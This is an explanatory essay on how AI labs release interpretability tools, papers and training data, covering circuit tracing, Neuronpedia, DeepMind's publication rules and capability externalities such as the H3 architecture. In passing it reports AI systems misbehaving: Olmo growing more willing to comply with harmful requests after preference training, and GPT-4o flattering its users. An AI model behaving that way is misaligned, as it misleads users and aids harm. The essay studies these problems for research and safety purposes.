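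Later coverage has focused more on the effects of the rules than on their content. Nolan reported in August 2026 that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. The figures came from Zeki Data, which tracks the movement of technical staff. Zeki's researchers said the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Current and former employees also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and frustration about Google's place in the AI race, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

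In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* described a contract clause that barred some DeepMind staff in Britain from ever criticising the company. An executive had told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who leave, and the company dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires. The clause may have discouraged former employees from talking about how DeepMind reviews papers, though it is unrelated to that review. None of this later coverage reports that DeepMind has relaxed the 2025 rules.

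Slow review can explain a tool released without its paper only if code is approved faster than papers, and these reports do not discuss how code is approved. DeepMind can release a tool and a paper together under the stricter rules, as it did with Gemma Scope 2. Approval dates for the tool and the paper from one project would be direct evidence, as would a paper published six months after its tool with a statement from its authors that it had been under embargo.

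### Recruits, users and standards

A company can gain from giving away a useful tool. Researchers who learn the tool become easier to hire, some of them fix or extend it for free, and its file formats may become the standard.

Neuronpedia shows how far a release can spread. Lin writes that it began in 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small, built with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team, and it now hosts components from several laboratories. When Neuronpedia's team opened the site's code, they hoped outside researchers would build the technical parts of their own projects, because the team's limited engineering time had restricted how many collaborations they could take on. The team also offered a way to export data about a new kind of autoencoder so that others could load it into their own copies of the site.

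These benefits explain why a company would release a tool, but not why it would withhold the paper, since papers also attract recruits. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a "career killer", as quoted by ITdaily. A company that mainly wanted recruits and influence would do best to publish both, so one that withholds the paper must have another motive as well.

A company that wants users and contributors for a tool would normally maintain it and respond to suggested changes. OpenAI soon stopped updating the Transformer Debugger, which suggests that building a community around it was not a high priority for long.

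### Whether the tool gives the idea away

Withholding a paper protects an insight only if outsiders cannot work it out from the tool, and some kinds of insight are much easier to recover than others.

A programmer can usually recover a method from the released code. Someone who had not read OpenAI's paper on sparse autoencoders, for example, could still find its central step, the TopK rule, in the code. Recovering the evidence takes more work, because the programmer has to run the method on a model and measure how often it fails. Outsiders cannot recover findings about a closed model, such as the result of the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the code of a tool like the Jacobian lens.

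A laboratory can release readable code and still keep findings about its own model secret, but it can't expect to keep the method secret for long. To protect the method, it would have to host the tool as a service or release it without source code, as companies often do with commercial software.

AI coding agents make it easier to take a tool apart. Lin reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a new application from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no corrections. Reusing an interface is easier than working out a research insight, but this example is from March 2025, and coding agents can probably do more now.

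Employees also take ideas with them when they change companies. Albergotti asked people at leading laboratories whether secrecy slows progress, and they tended to say it doesn't, because staff move so quickly that the research might as well be public. Hassabis disagrees, though he gave no estimate of the effect. According to Zeki's figures, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to one of three competitors (Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI). Some knowledge may spread this way even if a laboratory releases nothing, and it reaches rival companies before universities.

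#### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a tool has a benefit of 8 and a downside of 2, while releasing its paper has a benefit of 10 and a downside of 12. Let *r* be the chance that outsiders recover the paper's content from the tool.

Releasing both: (8 − 2) + (10 − 12) = 4

Releasing the tool alone: (8 − 2) + *r*(10 − 12) = 6 − 2*r*

Gain from withholding the paper: (6 − 2*r*) − 4 = 2(1 − *r*)

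The laboratory gains 2 by withholding the paper if outsiders can recover none of its content, and 1 if they have an even chance of recovering it. As *r*, the chance of recovery, approaches 1, the gain disappears because outsiders get the content anyway.

The calculation assumes that recovering the paper's content brings both its full benefit and its full harm. That may be wrong, since a rival company has more staff and computing power for reconstructing a method than a university group does. In the extreme case, only rivals recover the content, which causes the full harm of 12 and brings none of the benefit. Releasing the tool alone is then worth 6 − 12*r*, and withholding the paper is the better choice only if *r* is below one sixth.

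| Chance of recovery (*r*) | Both released | Tool alone, if everyone can recover the content | Tool alone, if only rivals can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.2 | −4.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −6 |

The example also assumes that the tool is just as useful without the paper, but users who don't know how often a tool is wrong may misread its results. At *r* = 0.5, withholding the paper becomes a mistake if such misreading lowers the tool's benefit from 8 to below 7.

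Another assumption is that everyone agrees on the costs. A company will count a competitor's progress as a cost, but other people may not. The Next Web reported that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, criticised DeepMind's restrictions because researchers across industries would lose access to its work. Suppose that only 3 of the paper's 12 units of cost are harm to the public and the rest is lost commercial advantage. Releasing both the tool and the paper is then worth 13 to the public, and releasing the tool alone is worth 6 + 7*r*. Releasing both is better for the public unless recovery is certain (*r* = 1), in which case the two choices are equal.

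Delay also changes the result. Suppose that outsiders are certain to recover the paper's content, but only after six months, and that its benefits and costs would be spread evenly over two years. Three quarters of both would then still occur. Releasing the tool alone is worth 6 − 2 × 0.75 = 4.5, so the laboratory gains 0.5 by withholding the paper.

The timing of the harm matters more than this small gain suggests. If rivals could only have profited from the paper during the first six months, the delay prevents all the harm and keeps 7.5 of the benefit, for a total of 6 + 7.5 = 13.5. This is the commercial case for an embargo like DeepMind's. If the harm would be just as bad six months later, the laboratory loses some of the benefit and prevents none of the harm. The total is then 6 + 7.5 − 12 = 1.5, which is worse than publishing both at the start.

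### Why a laboratory might publish the paper and keep the tool

Laboratories also publish papers while withholding the tools, as Anthropic did with its work on features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They may do this because, among other reasons, a tool for a closed model could be useless to outsiders or expose the model.

Research culture favours papers because researchers build their careers on them and other scientists can learn from them without running the code. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlini understood its policy as publishing safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage, while keeping its work on model training and product design private. Under such a policy, a company could publish a safety finding but withhold the internal software that produced it. Carlini based his account on more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic staff and acknowledged that he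 had received some special treatment.

Preparing code for release can also take a lot of work. Research code only has to work for the people who wrote it, and it may depend on internal systems that nobody else has. Lin writes that before Neuronpedia could open its code, the team had to think about security, keeping older features working and letting other people extend the software. The structure of its database had been changing significantly from week to week. For about two months, the team put most major changes on hold while it reorganised, cleaned up and documented the code.

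After the release, the team still planned to write tests for every part of the system, produce tutorials and automate data processing. It also had to be more careful about changing the database, because a change could now break other people's copies of the site. In the worked example, all of this work would count towards the tool's cost, and for a small team it could easily be the largest part.

Most interpretability code should take much less work to prepare than Neuronpedia, a large website with several connected services and more than 4 terabytes of public data. A laboratory can also decline to do the work that comes after release, as Anthropic did with the Jacobian lens.

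## How open tools speed up outside research

Preparing a tool for release is worthwhile only if it lets outsiders do something they could not do before. Circuit tracing, Anthropic's method for diagramming the steps behind a model's output, is a good example because several groups have used it and reported what they found. When Anthropic released the software, it wrote that it looked forward to applications of the tools and to extensions that would improve them.

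### From release to result

To trace a circuit, a researcher has to train networks that split a model's activations into features, work out which features influenced the output, display and label the result, and then change some features to check the explanation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, found several libraries for the first step but only one for any of the others, and the existing software did not fit together well. Many researchers had therefore studied features, but few had assembled them into circuits.

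Their own library, circuit-tracer, does the last three jobs. The user supplies the name of an open-weight model, a set of transcoders for it and a single prompt, whereas earlier software needed a dataset of prompts. The library selects the most likely next tokens until it has ten or they cover 95% of the probability, whichever comes first, and calculates how much each feature contributed to them.

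To make this calculation exact, the library holds some parts of the network fixed, including the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The input to any feature *t* is then a simple sum:

input(*t*) = constant + Σ *E*(*s* → *t*)

Here *s* is any token of the prompt, earlier feature or error term (whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce). *E*(*s* → *t*) is the direct effect of *s* on *t*, and the links in the diagram show these effects. A single backward pass through the network gives all the effects on one target. An older method switched off each feature in turn and reran the model, so a prompt with 5,000 active features needed about 5,000 runs. But because the backward pass holds the attention pattern fixed, the diagram often can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

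Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat an experiment Anthropic had run on Claude. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and added features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Anyone can repeat this test, because Gemma's parameters are public.

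The circuit-tracer tool needs transcoders, and most outsiders could not afford to train a full set. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the original Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, not counting one preparatory step. The company also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly the size of a million copies of English Wikipedia. The circuit-tracer team took its first Gemma transcoders from that release and trained others for Llama and Qwen models.

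Users also need hardware that can run the model. The library keeps large parts of the transcoders on disk until they are needed, which raised the limit for open circuit-finding software from models of 2 billion parameters to 14 billion. Gemma-2-2B fits on the free GPUs in Google Colab. On Neuronpedia, people can trace circuits in a browser without writing code or providing their own hardware.

Hosting interpretability tools is expensive because software that gives researchers access to a model's internals usually runs slowly. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which adds that access to vLLM, a fast program for serving language models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports the developer's own benchmarks, in which interp-engine had more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model. It also finished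 a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model about seven times sooner. Lin says the extra speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models and raise its usage limits.

The engine also defines 34 standard points at which researchers can read or change activations, with the same names in every supported architecture. Two teams studying different models can therefore be sure that they measured the same thing. Circuit diagrams have a shared format too. In June 2025, Neuronpedia published a specification and a checking tool for them, and it accepts uploads from people who used other software or models.

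Researchers can find errors in open tools by comparing their outputs. Lin's team compared interp-engine's output on more than 50 models with that of other engines, and found and helped fix several wrong outputs in the others. Such bugs can distort every study that relies on the engine, and a team that uses only private software has nothing to compare its output with.

Users have also extended circuit-tracer well beyond its first version:

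- A user called speediedan added the option of tracing back from any chosen token, or from the difference between two tokens, according to the release notes from Decode Research, which now maintains the library.
- A version from January 2026 works with any model in the Transformers library once the user has written a short mapping, as Neuronpedia reported. It relies on NNsight, a separate open library for reading and changing activations.
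- OpenMOSS, a research group, added components that explain attention, which addresses the main gap in the original diagrams. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia could generate these fuller diagrams for Qwen3-1.7B.
- Researchers at Meta used the library for a paper and trained their own transcoders for it, and one of them helped Hanna add support for that type.

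The Python Package Index page for the *circuit-tracer* library now lists components for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Some of what users contribute is practical knowledge that saves the next team weeks of work. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint review of circuit tracing. They had trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and scored them on 260 prompts. A promising design that needs fewer computing resources was no better than the ordinary one. They also found that people who want a simple diagram should train transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as they want in the end, then remove the least important ones.

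### The case for improvement through use

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long supported interpretability research. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argued that researchers should keep their work private once it could significantly advance AI capabilities. In a comment on the post, 1a3orn replied that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they think of interpretability as mainly a theory.

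1a3orn considers interpretability partly a technology, and technologies improve through use. Early cars went through many small changes before they became good. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained, corrected a line of documentation or rewrote a component. If one great insight will solve interpretability, a small group could keep that insight private without doing much harm. But if the solution is an excellent software package that everyone uses to look inside their models, secrecy prevents the use that would make the package excellent.

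1a3orn accepted that open tools would probably speed up capabilities as well, but thought the tradeoff worthwhile. 1a3orn would prefer a world where capabilities arrive six months early but everyone can inspect their models fairly easily. At the end of the comment, 1a3orn acknowledged that this framing of the problem could be wrong.

Soares's own post contains the strongest reply, that tinkering does not have to be public. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share everything with one another and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. Its members could report bugs and suggest features just as the public does. He also thought the right policy would change over time. In 2023 he guessed that the field was far from any dangerous insight and that secrecy would stunt its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would first come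 across serious capability gains, and would have to go private before it did. 1a3orn explains why a young technology should be open, but not how to tell when the openness should end.

Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning, built a tool that searches circuit diagrams for recurring patterns, a technique from systems biology. Zach Goldfine was still working through an introductory course when he built software for replicating interpretability papers. He used it on six open models for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper. A private network would probably not have invited either of them. It might also have excluded Meta, which builds frontier models and could hardly promise not to advance capabilities.

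The scale is much smaller than PyTorch's, though. In its July 2026 post on the *jacobian-lens* release, Neuronpedia reported a surge of contributions to SAELens, an open library for training sparse autoencoders. It thanked four community members by username, along with the library's lead developer. A private network could easily find four people, but openness matters more for finding the right ones, since nobody knows in advance who they will be.

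### Goodfire's study of Ai2's training data

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, publishes its Olmo language models with the data and instructions used to make them. Goodfire used this material to find out why training had produced unwanted behavior in a model, and Ai2 described the study in September 2026.

The study was about preference training, a late stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust it towards the preferred one. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. Each is easy to read, but nobody can predict their combined effect by reading them.

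Goodfire's researchers developed predictive data debugging, a method for estimating, before a full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or suppress. They tried it on a measurable problem in Olmo, which preference training had made more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

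The researchers traced part of the change to particular pairs in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset. In these pairs, the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. They then made targeted changes and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains. They could compare each result with Ai2's official versions of the model from different stages of training, so they didn't have to guess which stage caused an effect.

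The method also revealed a change that developers would be unlikely to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The example is silly, but companies can only write tests for problems they have imagined, so they could miss a serious problem that is just as unexpected.

Ai2 has an interest in showing that its openness is useful, and Goodfire sells similar services. Even so, the study clearly depended on the release. With only the finished model, Goodfire could have observed the harmful answers but could not have traced them to individual training pairs. Anthropic was likewise able to trace Claude's wrong-language replies to their source because it had the training data. For Goodfire, the decisive release was data and intermediate models rather than an interpretability tool, so the study is better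 evidence for openness about training than for releasing tools alone.

### What would have happened anyway

By August 2025, a little over two months after circuit-tracer's release, users had generated more than 7,000 circuit diagrams on Neuronpedia, or roughly 100 a day. However, a single visitor can make dozens, and the total does not indicate how many were informative.

Figures from GitHub, the site where developers share code, have the same weakness. Neuronpedia's code had 794 stars and 98 forks in April 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, and SAELens has about 1,000 stars and 196 forks, according to the Decode Research page. Forks, which are copies that people can modify, are better evidence of use than stars, which are bookmarks, but many people never change their forks.

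Neuronpedia's history shows that people can use a tool heavily even when its research value is limited. One of the site's early experiments became a game in which people wrote explanations for neurons in GPT-2. Lin reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The team closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question and was not the most useful thing the site could do.

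A harder problem is that some of the research would have happened without the release. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote an open circuit-tracing library at about the same time as circuit-tracer. Goodfire trained transcoders for GPT-2 and tested them on predicting that a war ends in a later year than it began, a task whose circuit researchers already understood. Both groups wrote their own software, working from Anthropic's published method. The joint review also describes a finding about how Llama-3.2-1B tracks the ends of clauses, which came from work Hanna and a colleague had published before circuit-tracer existed.

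So a good paper was enough for groups with skilled engineers, and the library mostly saved them time. It probably helped people like Kenney and Goldfine more, because they could start from working software and hosted models. This is an inference, since neither has said what he would have done without it.

The value of released code may also be falling. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool or starting a project often costs only a few dollars and takes a well-written prompt to an AI model. If they are right, code is now the easiest part of a release to replace. Trained components still take a lot of computing to produce, and outsiders can't study a closed model unless its developer gives them access. Releasing trained components or providing access to closed models should therefore speed up future research more than releasing code.

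Outsiders train some components themselves. Neuronpedia's front page lists sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 by David Chanin, who leads SAELens, and others for OpenAI's open models by Andy Arditi. Gemma Scope is the strongest case for the argument that a release made new research possible, because few individuals could match all of it.

A better test would compare how many findings researchers made about similar open-weight models with and without released components. Even then, a higher count for the models with released components could mean that the release had shifted research from other work rather than increased the total. Gemma-2-2B is the model used in the library's main examples, in the free notebook and on Neuronpedia, so some of the people who studied it would otherwise have studied something else.

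### Small models and few maintainers

Outsiders can use these tools only on models whose weights they can access, and small models do not always behave like large ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that many of Anthropic's findings replicated on small models, but that the behaviours and mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Andy Xu, an outsider, trained a natural language autoencoder for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neuronpedia's team found that it worked surprisingly well on simple concepts, but they could not reproduce the result in which a model plans a rhyme in advance. Such a failure is hard to interpret because the small model may not plan ahead, or the small autoencoder may have missed the planning.

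This limit has eased as open models and the software for them have improved. Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. None of these models is a closed flagship model, so outsiders still can't check whether a mechanism they find in Llama also exists in Claude or Gemini.

Research software also needs a maintainer, and OpenAI's Transformer Debugger did not have one for long. Circuit-tracer began as a fellowship project and could also have been left unmaintained, but Decode Research took it over and Hanna has kept it up to date. The arrangement is still informal. The version on PyPI, which users get if they install the library by name, comes from an outside developer's copy of the code rather than from Decode Research's repository. Interp-engine may be more likely to stay maintained, because Neuronpedia's own services depend on it.

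### Concentration on one method

A popular tool can also keep researchers working on a method whose results don't justify the attention. A newcomer who chooses sparse autoencoders can start with trained autoencoders, tutorials and a website full of labelled features. A newcomer who wants to try a different method has to build most of that first.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which did worse in its tests than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights trained to detect one chosen concept. That December, the same team published *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* and gave outside researchers a huge supply of components for a method the team had partly moved away from.

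The weaknesses of sparse autoencoders do not make their release a mistake. They can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. Researchers also disagree about how weak the method is. AxBench, a benchmark of ways to steer a model's behaviour, concluded that even simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, but a later paper replied that sparse autoencoders can win. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page on Stanford University's website, presents a comic rap from June 2026 about the dispute, with a verse against each side.

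Transcoders, which circuit-tracer depends on, have a related weakness. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues found that circuit diagrams of addition instead show what looks like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs and no sign of the helix or the trigonometry. A researcher who had only this tool could misunderstand how the model adds. In many other diagrams, the error terms are so large that they hide the circuit altogether.

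Open tools have helped people discover these problems because outsiders could test the components themselves. Chanin has added a benchmark to SAELens with 16,000 artificial features whose true values are known, so developers can measure how many a sparse autoencoder recovers. By adding AxBench, Neuronpedia also let users search for concepts that did not come from a sparse autoencoder.

Posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, suggest that the field has not got stuck on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In April 2025 Neuronpedia was announcing new kinds of SAE. Its headlines in 2026 have featured natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and a viewer for attention heads, none of which needs an SAE, although Neuronpedia also promised "more SAEs" in its May and June posts.

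## How findings and tools can advance capabilities or be misused

Anyone can download an open tool, including developers who want to make AI more powerful and people who want to remove a model's safeguards. Researchers call it a capability externality when safety research unintentionally helps those developers. Misuse is deliberate and usually involves different people and a different part of the release.

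### The argument that interpretability could speed up AI

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether their colleagues should publish research on the mechanisms inside neural networks. They thought publication was good by default because it lets people build on one another's results, brings useful criticism and attracts newcomers to the field. They worried most that some findings might advance capabilities more than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They also asked other researchers for their opinions and published the answers alongside their argument.

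The argument starts from the claim that understanding a system makes it easier to improve, as better biology led to better medicine. Hobbhahn and Chan saw several ways this could happen with neural networks. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable, though they knew of no example. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. A tool might shorten trial and error, because developers who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner. They admitted that the history of AI offers only weak evidence that understanding helps, since most advances came from a few broad ideas and a great deal of experimentation, with little detailed understanding of any network.

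Stephen Casper replied that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them worse at their task, and that publishing such methods might be especially important. He also saw no reason to single out interpretability, since any basic machine learning research could have the same effect. Richard thought almost all of this research was clearly worth publishing and that the field had much bigger problems. Casper's trade-off applies to methods that change how developers build or train a network. It is less reassuring for a tool like circuit-tracer, which helps people understand a model without making it less capable.

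Hobbhahn and Chan also suspected that usefulness for safety and usefulness for capabilities rise together, since both depend on how much a method reveals. If so, the lack of capability gains from interpretability is not very comforting, because it may only mean that the methods are still too weak to be useful for anything. Lucius agreed, and thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. People who understood models that well could probably also design far better architectures than today's, which Lucius believed researchers had found mostly by guesswork.

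Neel Nanda expected the same correlation but reached a different conclusion. He argued that people should give up on interpretability if it stays weak, and that if it succeeds, it will help both safety and capabilities but still be much better on balance than most capabilities work. He therefore wanted researchers to look for exceptions, meaning results that would directly help someone build a stronger model without improving understanding of models.

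Hobbhahn and Chan also considered whether progress that comes from understanding might be safer than progress from larger models and trial and error, because the resulting systems might be easier to interpret. But they expected other developers to modify any such architecture until it was hard to interpret again.

They also claimed that a few publications may account for most of the effect. The paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, probably changed AI more than thousands of others. A good explanation of superposition, the way a network stores more features than it has neurons, might have a similar effect. It could make models much easier to understand and also let developers train them with a tenth of the computing power.

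Because the harm is concentrated in a few findings, a group's clean record is weak evidence that its next publication will be safe. If one published finding in a hundred did serious harm (an invented figure), a group that published 20 would still have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of doing none. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that the benefits are just as concentrated, which makes the point hard to apply to any single decision.

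Nanda thought researchers could not realistically predict who might later build on a fundamental insight, and that trying to would paralyse them. He considered superposition well worth studying despite the risk. He and Casper both put more weight on the choice of project, since research that is too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. That advice is sensible when a project's dangers are obvious at the start, but it helps less with basic research, where researchers may not know they have a major finding until they finish.

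### What the number of researchers implies

Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter took this as a strong reason to publish, because each interpretability paper adds a lot to progress in interpretability and almost nothing to progress in capabilities. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post about the H3 architecture, drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that any advance in interpretability can serve either field, and that most of the uses will be in capabilities research because it is easier and better staffed.

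Which field gains more from a paper depends on more than the number of researchers in each. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and each has a 1% chance of finding a use for a new paper. On average, the paper leads to one use in interpretability and 100 in capabilities, as the second commenter feared. But relative to its size, each field gains equally, with one use for every 100 researchers. By that measure, publication favours interpretability only if the average capabilities researcher is less likely than the average interpretability researcher to find a use for the paper, or gains less from it.

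Both conditions seem likely for most papers. Interpretability researchers read the work more closely, and much of it has no obvious application to building models. Another commenter on the H3 post added that one more solution to an easy problem makes little difference because there are usually many already, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem can be extremely valuable. A finding as general as an explanation of superposition could still be an exception.

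### The H3 architecture

The H3 architecture is the main historical example of interpretability research advancing AI capabilities as a side effect. Fu and his co-authors, most of them at Stanford University, described it in December 2022. Chan wrote in a comment on the H3 post that concern about the architecture was one reason for his discussion with Hobbhahn.

In a transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the amount of work grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model reads the text in order and carries forward a running summary, called the state. The work then grows almost in proportion to the length. At each step *i*, the layer updates its state *x* from the input *u* and produces an output *y*:

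*x*ᵢ = *A x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C x*ᵢ + *D u*ᵢ

A state space model learns the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* from data. These models were efficient in principle, but they predicted language worse than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) asked in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* whether the architecture lacked some ability or had just received less money and tuning.

They took their tests from Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues had argued that this kind of ability accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its capacity to pick up a pattern from the prompt without further training.

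In the induction head test, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must recall the token that followed the marker the first time. The associative recall test uses several pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the right answer is 2. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly on the first test and imperfectly on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens that were far apart.

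They designed H3 to do both:

output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed versions of the input, as in attention, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. In the example above, the shift layer keeps the most recent tokens, so it can detect that the token before "2" was "a". The first multiplication then passes the "2" to the diagonal layer, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by *Q* outputs the "2".

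The table compares small two-layer models' test scores with larger models' results on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The hybrids in the last column keep two ordinary attention layers.

| Architecture | Induction head test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | Not reported |
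| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | Not applicable |

H3 alone came within 0.4 points of the transformer, and the hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. These predicted text better than transformers of the same size, did better on most tasks in a standard language benchmark and generated text 2.4 times faster.

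The interpretability finding helped the team decide what to test for. The parts of the new layer came from other work, including earlier state space models and linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. Much of the practical speed came from FlashConv, a separate algorithm that uses the hardware more efficiently. Fu and colleagues also credited associative recall, the second test, to a different earlier source, so they might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper.

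The results for the models without attention are the best evidence that the finding mattered. The two older designs failed the tests and trailed the transformer by 3.4 and 4.3 points, while H3 passed and closed most of the gap. The finding seems to have contributed less to the hybrids. Gated State Spaces scored close to random guessing on the induction head test, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid and also beat the transformer. The attention layers can probably do the recall themselves. If so, the recall ability that Fu and colleagues built into H3 added little to the version that outperformed transformers. The models compared had about 125 million parameters, and the gap could differ at larger sizes.

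Hyena, a later architecture, built on H3, and its developers also credited research on how transformers work internally as an inspiration. The H3 post's author thought neither design would speed up AI much and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing more seriously after seeing a real example.

Chan was less persuaded. He knew of other developers who had credited interpretability for an advance, but none of those advances, as far as he knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He attributed this to the "bitter lesson", an influential observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that rely on human insight. He added that because so few of these advances last, little can be learned about the risk from any one case, and one that did last could have a very large effect.

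In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) still listed H3 and a later design called BASED as successes. He credited the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, a narrower claim than improving AI models in general. Neither he nor Chan traced whether ideas from H3 later entered commercial systems, so that remains possible. H3 is solid evidence that a published finding can contribute to a competitive architecture, but it does little to show that publishing the finding sped up the most advanced AI.

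### Interpretability as a way to improve models

Potts, who works at Stanford, wrote his review for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. Among other criticisms, he addressed the claim that the field had not produced better models. He cited work from 2013, in which two researchers used a new method for analysing image classifiers to build one with state-of-the-art results. More recently, researchers had improved image models after discovering what he calls register tokens, and language models after studying tokens that attract an unusual amount of attention.

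Potts's most important example for current AI is how transformers represent the order of words. Researchers studied the weaknesses of early methods and developed replacements that helped make today's very long prompts possible. One commenter on the H3 post also counted better encodings of word order among the few lasting structural changes to neural networks. Potts and Chan disagree partly about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, while others would call much of it ordinary machine-learning research. A rule against publishing interpretability findings would not have covered most of that work.

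Potts found much less to report on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its replies, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or a feature to diagnose it. His account fits poorly with the idea that benefits to safety and capabilities rise together, because the capability gains came first. A commenter on the H3 post complained similarly that more and better papers used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment. Others replied with counterexamples, including methods that make a model more truthful or change its behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations.

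The safety record has improved since then. In 2026, Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder to trace Claude's wrong-language replies to faulty training examples, and Goodfire found the preference data that had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Both findings also gave the developers a better product, so they are hard to classify as only safety or only capabilities work.

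Goodfire has used interpretability to train a model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the false statements that Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B makes in long answers. Their paper, *Features as Rewards*, was one of those Goodfire had promised in February 2026. In its summary of the paper, Goodfire presents the work as the first concrete demonstration of its plan to guide training with interpretability.

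The usual way to train a model for accuracy is to have a stronger model check each claim, which is slow and expensive. Prasad and colleagues paid that cost once and then trained probes to predict the result from Gemma's activations:

1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, marked which claims in the answers were false.
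2. The team trained one probe to find the claims in a text and another to estimate the chance that each was false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then write the change.
4. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimated whether the change had fixed the problem.

The reward for each attempt was a simple product:

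reward = legibility × substance × probe score

Here "substance" means the reply stayed on topic. A copy of Gemma judged the first two factors, and reinforcement learning then made high-scoring changes more likely. Prasad and colleagues report that each rewarded change cost about 90 times less with the probes than with the original checking.

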